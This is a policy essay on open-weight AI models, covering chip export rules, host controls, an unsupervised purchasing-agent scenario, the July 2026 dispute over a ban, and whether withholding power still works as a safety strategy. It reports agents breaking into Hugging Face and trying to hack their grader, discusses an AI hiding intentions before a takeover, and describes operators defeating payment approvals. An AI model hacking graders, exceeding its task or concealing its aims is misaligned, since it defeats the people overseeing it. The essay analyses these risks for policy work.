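A site such as Hugging Face can refuse an upload, delete a file, or make people log in and accept terms before downloading. As with DeCSS and the gun files, these controls mostly stop casual users. Strict removal would also hamper security testers who use modified models lawfully. Hugging Face's removals so far have been inconsistent.

Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers can filter requests and close accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act against misuse. That is plausible for customers who want convenience, but a customer who dislikes the filters can download the weights and run the model on a rented server.

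US officials have considered putting more pressure on hosts. A September article in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's remark that sanctions were "on the table". Liability would probably remove the models from American sites quickly, but it would not reach sites in China. Lawful users would also lose models such as GLM-5.2, which Hugging Face itself needed in July to investigate a break-in.

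Uren thought the US government seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on its Entity List. The list restricts what people may sell to a listed company, but not what that company gives away. Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, when it was called Zhipu, and has published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 since then.

### Chips and rented computing power

Export controls can still reduce the risks after a model's release, but "only at the right chokepoints", according to *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). Published weights are a poor chokepoint. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check every customer's identity, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. Chips are a more promising chokepoint because few companies can make the most advanced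 ones.

American export law has moved away from controlling model weights and toward controlling chips. A rule from January 2025 would have controlled the export of some closed models' weights, but it excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes. The government never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it formally withdrew the export category for model weights and tightened the rules on chips.

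The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. A supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that were already doing this have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence. The government will consider each application separately.

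Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on eight-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals roughly 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each.

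That threshold is high for someone running a downloaded model. One server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to run GLM-5.3, and uses about 1% of the threshold. A Chinese company could apparently run many more copies by renting from separate data centres, because the rule adds up capacity only within one data centre or across linked ones. Training a large model across unlinked sites would be much harder.

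The rule therefore mainly limits who can train the next open-weight model, and it may lengthen the capability lag. It does almost nothing to restrain a careless operator who already has the weights. The remote-use rule doesn't cover an operator in Ohio or Hamburg, however many chips they rent. Smaller models run on home computers, and a chip maker normally can't see how its chips are used after it sells them.

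The rule also burdens lawful users. Data centres have to investigate who owns their customers. Buyers of advanced chips in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences because US officials think chips sold there are more likely to end up elsewhere. US-owned companies are exempt from this requirement if the seller reports the sale. The rule does not apply to commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops.

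A different approach would be to require every company that rents out large amounts of computing power to identify its customers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* describes an existing rule that partly does this. Exporters of H200s must explain how the recipient will check its customers, and must list intended remote users in certain countries. A general requirement would make it harder to run a large model anonymously, but a company that had carelessly switched off its agent's approval step would still pass the identity check.

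### An agent with a server, an email account and a bank card

Suppose a retailer uses GLM-5.3 as a purchasing agent that finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email and pays deposits by card or bank transfer. The retailer has turned off every approval requirement. At $2 per chip-hour, renting a server with eight chips costs $16 an hour, or $11,520 for 30 days.

| What the agent needs | What the provider can do | Who escapes | Cost to lawful users |
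|---|---|---|---|
| Rented processors | Close the account, which stops the agent until it has another machine | People with their own chips or stolen access | Identity checks, and lost work after a mistaken ban |
| Email account | Limit messages, ask for a phone number, suspend the account | People with their own mail server or stolen accounts | Genuine business email that gets blocked as spam |
| Payment method | Refuse, delay or cap payments | People who use stolen cards or cryptocurrency | Declined purchases and frozen accounts |

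A fraudster posing as a supplier emails the agent to ask for a $40,000 deposit, and the agent agrees. The computing company has no reason to act, because its customer pays its bills and uses its chips. The email provider handles only a few ordinary business messages. Gmail's limit of about 500 messages a day for free accounts would stop an agent from sending bulk spam, but not from sending twenty emails to suppliers.

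The bank is likely to be the first company to notice something odd, because the retailer has never paid this supplier before. The bank can hold the payment and ask the retailer to confirm it. European banks must usually ask for two kinds of proof before an online payment, such as a password and a code sent to a phone, with exceptions for small amounts. The operator's software can't switch off this approval step, but the retailer can still defeat it by having the codes forwarded to the agent.

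A spending cap is harder to defeat. If the retailer's only payment method is a card with a $5,000 monthly limit, the agent can't send $40,000, whatever it concludes about the supplier. Identity checks are much less useful against careless operators. Banks and hosts designed them to catch criminals, but a careless operator is usually a customer with a real name and a good payment record.

Checks by several companies add less protection than they seem to, because an operator who looks respectable to an email provider will probably look respectable to a bank as well. If three companies each had an independent 50% chance of stopping a harmful agent, it would get past all three one time in eight. The true chance is higher because the companies are likely to miss the same operators.

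AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), which opposes restrictions on open models, relies heavily on controls held by other companies. Banks can block transactions, social media companies can moderate posts, and security firms can fix software flaws. Sellers of fertiliser and synthetic DNA can control what people need to make weapons. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* argues that policymakers pay too much attention to chips and too little to the cloud services, identity systems and monitoring tools through which AI affects the world.

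These controls work against any model, open or closed. They are strongest when an agent needs money or physical goods, and weakest when it breaks into other people's computers, where it could run copies of itself without renting anything.

Websites also have trouble telling when a visitor is an agent. A closed developer can put hidden marks in its model's output, but Tse and colleagues point out that people who run a model locally can omit or remove them. A site can still look for inhuman speed or repetition. If it blocks all automated visitors, it also shuts out people whose agents are doing something harmless, such as comparing prices.

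### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

The possible US ban on Chinese open-weight models set off a public argument in July 2026. On July 24 a group including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face, Mistral and Mozilla published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), which more than 230 companies and organisations eventually signed.

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that a wide community of researchers can find flaws a closed developer would miss. They also argue that open weights give customers control over their own data and keep them from being locked into one supplier. They want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and they want legal action against unlawful copying of closed models, without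 restrictions on distillation in general.

Dario Amodei replied in a statement published by Anthropic, which some people had accused of wanting a ban to protect its business. He wrote that the company had never advocated one, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He asked for three other measures:

- The US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
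- It should act against distillation on an industrial scale.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety testing before release.

Amodei worries most that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the US has, a risk that doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the weights. Misuse and badly aligned models come second. He thinks a ban on American businesses would not reduce misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. That is a good argument about attackers, but it doesn't apply to careless operators, many of whom probably are legitimate businesses. A ban might just move those operators to other open models, though.

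Neither side wants a ban, and both accept some action against unlawful distillation. They disagree about how much the government should do before anyone has been harmed. Amodei doubts the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He wants tests to settle such questions before a model is released.

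Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when people can repair the damage, as with most fraud. It is a poor rule for pathogens, because the weights would already be widely distributed by the time anyone had the evidence. Amodei's proposal also has a large gap, since he concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, which means China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation is possible because biological weapons threaten China as well. Anthropic has money at stake, and so do many of the signatories, who sell the chips, computers or services that people use to run open models.

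### Making whoever controls the use responsible

In *Responsibility follows control*, published on dri.es, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues that rules should hold each party responsible for what it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release. Sites that host weights would have to show where a file came from and that nobody had tampered with it. People who build products would be responsible for what an agent can reach and which actions need approval, and users would be responsible for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where manufacturers, drivers and bars have separate duties.

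Buytaert would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he thought one eventually would.

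Unlike most laws on AI models, this approach puts duties on the people who grant power to agents. A rule for product builders could require the maintainers of OpenClaw to turn approvals on by default, and many users would leave them on. But someone who writes their own scaffold is both the builder and the user. The threat of a lawsuit also does little good if the harm is irreversible or the operator can't pay for it.

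MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, puts more weight on the developer. He would address the risk from Chinese models through mandatory safety testing, as he would for any other model.

### Concentration of power

Restrictions on open models could leave a few companies in control of a technology that everyone needs. Closed developers can comply with licensing and liability rules more easily because they keep control of their models. AI Frontiers calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which small businesses and public agencies rent tools they can't inspect from a few firms. The July letter warns that a handful of closed models would become single points of failure. The June order against Anthropic illustrated this risk when one government letter cut off customers around the world.

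Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. The exemption would protect most small developers, but not one whose open model comes close to the best closed ones. Such a model is both the big companies' strongest competitor and the one that most needs testing. Public criteria and an independent tester would make it harder to use safety rules against competitors. The White House's framework is unpublished, so it gives outsiders no assurance against such misuse.

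Controls by online services also concentrate power. Three American companies have well over half of the world's cloud business, and a person whose bank or cloud provider closes their account by mistake may struggle to find out why. Spending caps and extra confirmation of large payments harm customers less than bans do, because the customer keeps the account.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) proposes that the US government pay for safer open models instead of restricting dangerous ones. The government would commit tens of billions of dollars to American developers for open-weight models that meet set standards for safety and performance, and would pay only on delivery. Government agencies would favour secure American open-weight models when they need to customise a model or run it themselves, and closed developers could sell the right to distil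 their models. This would reduce dependence on a few closed developers. Careful businesses might well choose the safer models, but an operator who wanted a model without safeguards could still download a different one.

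## Whether withholding power can still work as a safety strategy

Some plans for advanced AI accept that developers will build very capable models and try to keep those models safe by giving them little power. The plans differ in who must withhold that power, and open weights undermine some of them much more than others.

A developer can delay releasing a new model while testing it. This works only if the tests reveal any dangerous tendencies before the delay ends and nobody else offers the same capability without limits in the meantime. The developer also has to restrict the model within the company, which is harder than delaying a product. In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) writes that OpenAI and Anthropic both want AIs to do most of the work of developing better AIs, with people eventually just reading reports and experimental results. An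 unreleased model may therefore already have a great deal of power within the company.

In November, Dario Amodei promised that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Today's AI safety posts*). He would like a waiting period of 60 days or more. Two weeks is enough to stop a new model from immediately improving the next one, but it leaves little time to study how a model behaves on tasks that take days.

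The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants a stricter rule, under which no model could help build its successor until the public had used it for at least 90 days. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises the reasoning: a developer that can't trust a model with the public has even less reason to trust it to build a stronger one. The developer would still withhold power from the model under this rule, but it would withhold the power to do AI research instead of the power that customers grant. One drawback Patel would need to weigh is that earlier release also lets rivals train on the model's outputs earlier.

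Another plan is to use a very capable model only for narrow work, such as proving theorems or searching a read-only copy of a program for flaws. For this to work, people must be able to check the results, and the model must be unable to get around the limits on its tools. A developer can do this without anyone else's cooperation, but the limits apply only to the copies that the developer runs.

Society could also hand over power gradually, for instance by letting AI manage a shop's stock years before it manages a city's electricity. This works if early failures are small enough to recover from, if somebody notices them, and if the owners of important systems can refuse to connect a model. Open weights weaken this strategy less than one might expect, because even when anyone can download a model, the company that owns a power station still decides what to connect to it. People do, however,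 give AI control of their own computers and savings as quickly as they like.

### A simple timing model

Suppose a closed model reaches capability level C at time t, and an open-weight model reaches it at t + L, where L is the capability lag. Society needs a time R to prepare for people using level C without restrictions, for example by fixing software or stockpiling vaccines. If preparation begins at t, the period of unprotected exposure is

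E = max(0, R − L).

L is between four and seven months in most of the recent measurements. The table gives the result for a danger that takes three months to prepare for and for one that takes twelve.

| Lag | Society needs 3 months | Society needs 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Ready 1 month early | Exposed for 8 months |
| 7 months | Ready 4 months early | Exposed for 5 months |

If the developer had published its weights at t, society would have been exposed for all of R. Withholding them delays unrestricted use of level C by at most L. That is enough when R is three months, but when R is twelve months it removes only four to seven months of exposure. The delay will be shorter than L if somebody steals the weights, and could be shorter if another company sells a closed model of the same level with weak safeguards.

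Preparation can't begin until somebody outside the company knows what is coming. If the lag is four months and preparation takes three, defenders can be ready with a month to spare, but if the developer says nothing for the first two months, they will be ready a month too late. The time a developer keeps a finished model to itself adds to the published lag, but it protects nobody unless the developer uses it to warn or equip defenders, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

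The open-weight model's arrival date is uncertain too, because people can improve a model that is already public. A commenter on Andrew Dickson's 2025 essay *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* gives the example of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024. In the commenter's view, the s1 project's thousand worked examples made it cheap, seven months later, to turn that model into one that reasons at length. Nobody could have done this when the model was released. The commenter concludes that a government should judge a published model by its training compute and by how well it predicts text, not by what people can currently get it to do. In the timing model, level C could therefore arrive in public without a new release, and L could be shorter than the gap between launches suggests.

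Society also has to prepare for more than one level of capability. Suppose closed models reach a new level every 6 months, open models catch up 7 months later, and the same people need 12 months to prepare for each level before starting on the next. Even if developers withheld each closed model until open models caught up, society would be exposed to the first level for 5 months before it was prepared, the second for 11 and the third for 17. The backlog would keep growing.

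In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing the leading developers by even a year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. But if only the closed developers slowed down, open-weight developers would get closer to them. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to coordinate on slowing down, and then governments, including authoritarian ones.

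### Absolute and relative danger

In the timing model, level C is equally dangerous whenever it becomes public. That is right for absolute dangers, which level C creates regardless of what other people have. But a relative danger exists only while the person or AI using level C is ahead of those defending against it, or not far behind them.

Withholding can only delay an absolute danger. Mcmurchie (2026) describes this kind of danger in *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, writing that some capabilities of today's models, above all biological ones, will be just as deadly in 2035. Better safeguards on later models don't change an old model that people already have. Society can still reduce the danger by building physical defences, but until it finishes them, stronger models elsewhere don't help much.

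If a danger is relative, the lag still protects people after an open-weight model reaches level C, because defenders have something better by then. At the recent pace of Epoch AI's index, a lag of four to seven months gives defenders a lead of about five to eight points. Nobody has measured how many points of lead defenders need to contain a model that somebody has let loose, and the number probably varies a lot between kinds of attack.

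Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the forecast *AI 2027*, thinks governments and companies could contain the misuse of open models if their own systems were far enough ahead, though he says he is not confident about this. In an example quoted in Dickson's *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* (2026), he imagines a minor laboratory publishing in 2028 the equivalent of the best closed model of February 2027. By then, he thinks, governments and companies would have many superintelligent systems, which would probably discover any terrorists using the open model to build a weapon. Even if the terrorists released mirror life (organisms made of mirror-image molecules, against which ordinary defences might fail), he thinks those systems would know how to stop it or limit the damage.

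Dickson replies that this would take nearly worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, set up within about two years, and that *AI 2027* never mentions it. No single country could impose this surveillance on the others. He also points out that models can already help somewhat with biological weapons, while the superintelligent defenders do not exist yet.

His argument about timing is the better of the two. A relative defence depends on how far ahead defenders are when the open model is released, and Kokotajlo's example assumes a lead of about a year during extremely fast progress. The argument about surveillance is less decisive, because defenders can fix software or screen DNA orders without watching everyone who has a model.

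Defenders also need access to the stronger models. A developer that reserves its best model for a couple of hundred organisations keeps it from attackers, but also from every other hospital, council and volunteer programmer. This does little harm if the danger is absolute but weakens the defence if it is relative, in which case the developer should probably widen access for defenders well before an open-weight model catches up. Relying on AI defenders also risks creating what Carlsmith calls a coordination advantage.

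### Preparing for hacking

For hacking, UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed systems can act before the same capabilities become available without the same safeguards. Its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag was based on models released by June 2026, and it warned that this did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. In August, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks, so the window for that skill was under five months.

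Some preparations can be finished during the delay that withholding a model provides. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* examined 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. The median time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it was 19 days, so R is well under a month for a single known flaw in Firefox. Companies often take many weeks or months to repair the software they use.

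But a similar gap opens with every new fix, and the Firefox attacks that Ament and colleagues built with GLM-5.3 relied on one. Once attackers have such a model, defenders have only as long as it takes to build one attack, and a longer wait by a closed developer doesn't help with flaws that nobody has found yet. The lasting benefit of preparation time is that organisations can use it to change how they work. Mozilla, for example, has moved its small Firefox updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one, which shortens every later gap.

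Organisations also differ greatly in how fast they prepare. If 80% of them needed three months and the rest needed twelve, a lag of four months would leave a fifth of them exposed for eight months. Something like this seems to have happened in autumn 2026, when major software makers had been fixing flaws for months but attackers still found neglected security basics to exploit. Lambert cites a report that cyberattack responders were strained in October, and sees this as a sign of the system working. That is a fair reading for companies that can hire responders, but a small organisation without security staff may need years to prepare.

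The danger from hacking therefore depends largely on how attackers' capabilities compare with defenders', though where nobody applies the fixes, it depends on attackers' capabilities alone. A few more months before open-weight models catch up with closed ones would help defenders who are already working on the problem, but would do little for those who aren't.

### Preparing for biological attacks

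Defence against a pathogen takes years. Amodei's example in Anthropic's July statement is Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into production. If R is three years and L is seven months, society is exposed for 29 months. Withholding a model for another two months would cut that to 27.

Stronger models might shorten R by designing a vaccine quickly, but people would still have to test it, manufacture it and give it to billions while the pathogen spread. So this danger is close to absolute at present. If a model could really help an amateur cause a pandemic, keeping one company's copy closed would be a poor substitute for making sure nobody publishes an equivalent.

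Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on a blog about science and AI, takes a more relaxed view. It argues that governments dislike preparing for disasters but react strongly after a small one, so campaigners should save their effort for dangers that give no small warning. These include an AI takeover, because a clever AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. The post argues that bioterrorism would give a small warning, because the median number of deaths in the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists is zero, and AI will make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. It predicts that governments will panic and ban everything after the first AI-assisted attack that kills somebody.

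The post acknowledges that its main weakness is timing. Attacks are rare and AI improves quickly, so there might be no attack in the interval between slightly helpful models and very helpful ones. If serious attempts came once every two years on average and the interval lasted six months, the chance of at least one attempt would be only 22%. The post argues that better models would make attempts more frequent, and that hacking would get the public's attention anyway.

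A more serious weakness is that a ban would leave people with the models they already have, which is also a problem for the July letter's demand for demonstrated harm. If one of those models can do much more harm once somebody trains it further or gives it better tools, the warning has come too late.

### Whether loss of control is mainly a problem inside laboratories

Hacking and bioterrorism involve people who want to do harm. A separate risk is that a model acts against its operator, and many researchers think laboratories matter far more to that risk than downloaded copies do. Dickson heard this view from several of them in August 2024, when he visited Constellation, a research centre for AI safety. They expected closed models to stay well ahead of open ones, so a dangerous tendency would appear first inside a laboratory. The world would then have time to react, and developers would stop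 publishing models before one that dangerous became public.

He calls the view "Loss of Control is Mainly a Labs Problem", and his 2025 essay makes four objections to it:

- A laboratory might not tell anybody about a serious incident. The strongest public commitment he found, Anthropic's, covered summaries of tests on models it had deployed, not on those still in development.
- Researchers have no agreed standard for what would count as a serious sign of danger.
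- If one laboratory raised the alarm, others would probably keep publishing.
- Governments have not committed themselves to stopping them, and even a modest Californian bill met fierce opposition from the industry.

Developments since then mostly support him on the last two. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after admitting it couldn't control how people used the model, and the White House exempted open-weight models from its vetting plan. He also thought the lag, then estimated at about a year, was unrealistically short for negotiating and enforcing global rules. Recent estimates are closer to six months.

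danielms (2026), in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, takes the other side. This November post on LessWrong argues that the greatest danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build ever more powerful AIs until nobody can contain them. Open-weight models are not intelligent enough for this and can't work alone for long enough. The developers outside the frontier who might try it with them lack the computing power. The post concludes that governments should stop frontier development, which does not require banning open weights. Its author works for a company that serves open-weight models, and says so at the start.

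It is quite possible that the developer of the first model capable of taking over will never release it, since closed laboratories are ahead and use their best models internally first. If so, open weights would play no part in the first critical try, and danielms would be right about which danger comes first.

Dickson's worry about secrecy would matter even more in that case, because no customers or outside researchers would be there to notice a problem. The public did learn that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. But this incident had an outside victim, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden it. An incident confined to a developer's own machines would be much easier to hide. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the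 same continuing access as employees, and says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

The lack of an agreed standard would be just as much of a problem. Amodei believes that in 6 to 12 months a swarm with the same tendencies and more ability could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. He also acknowledges that the July incident is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. If people can disagree this much about a public incident, evidence from a secret model will not settle the matter quickly.

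Continued publishing by other laboratories would not affect the first dangerous model, since by assumption their models are weaker. It would matter L months later, when one of them reached the same level. Laws on open weights would also be irrelevant at first, as would any law that requires tests only before release, because the developer would never release the model. The bill that danielms favours, which would pause advanced development, and the limits on self-improvement that Amodei proposes do not have this gap.

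Laboratories will have dangerous models first, but they don't necessarily pose most of the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first dangerous model causes a catastrophe inside its laboratory and, if it doesn't, a 10% chance that an open-weight equivalent causes one later. The total risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10, or 19%, and the two sources contribute almost equally. If the laboratory's own models stayed safe and could stop 90% of the later catastrophes, the total would fall to 10.9%. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether the danger from an uncontrolled model depends on how powerful it is relative to controlled ones. A commenter on Dickson's essay thinks it does, and says we are better off if the more powerful developers have models they can control, because those models can defend against uncontrolled ones and compete with them for resources.

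Stopping frontier development would weaken this defence. If closed developers stopped just below the dangerous level, open-weight models would catch up within about L months, and defenders would no longer have anything stronger. People could then use better training and tools to try to push the published models past that level. danielms is probably right that they would lack the computing power for rapid self-improvement. A permanent stop would still have to cover open-weight developers and large amounts of rented computing power, so it would be broader than the post suggests.

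### Which strategies remain

A developer can't keep level C safe permanently by withholding power from its own model, because somebody else will publish an equivalent, and one careless operator may then be enough to make level C unsafe. For the same reason, holding a model back until researchers solve alignment won't work if that takes years and an equivalent is published within months. Requiring every user to keep approvals switched on also fails once the weights are public.

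Holding a model back during testing becomes a temporary measure. It is still worth doing when a few months are enough, for example to fix known software flaws, or when a test result might persuade other developers not to publish. It is worth much less if the developer keeps the result to itself.

Using a model only for narrow work remains a good way for a developer to limit its own copies. If the first dangerous model never leaves the laboratory, there are no other copies, and outsiders can't give the model more power. Withholding power could then work as its supporters intended, and the main threat to the strategy would be the developer's wish to use the model to help develop its successor.

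Handing over power gradually still works wherever a model needs something that a cautious owner can withhold, such as access to a power grid, a hospital's records or a large sum of money. It would not protect anyone from a pathogen that an amateur could make with a downloaded model and ordinary materials. Guarding against that danger requires limiting what the published model can do or preventing its publication.
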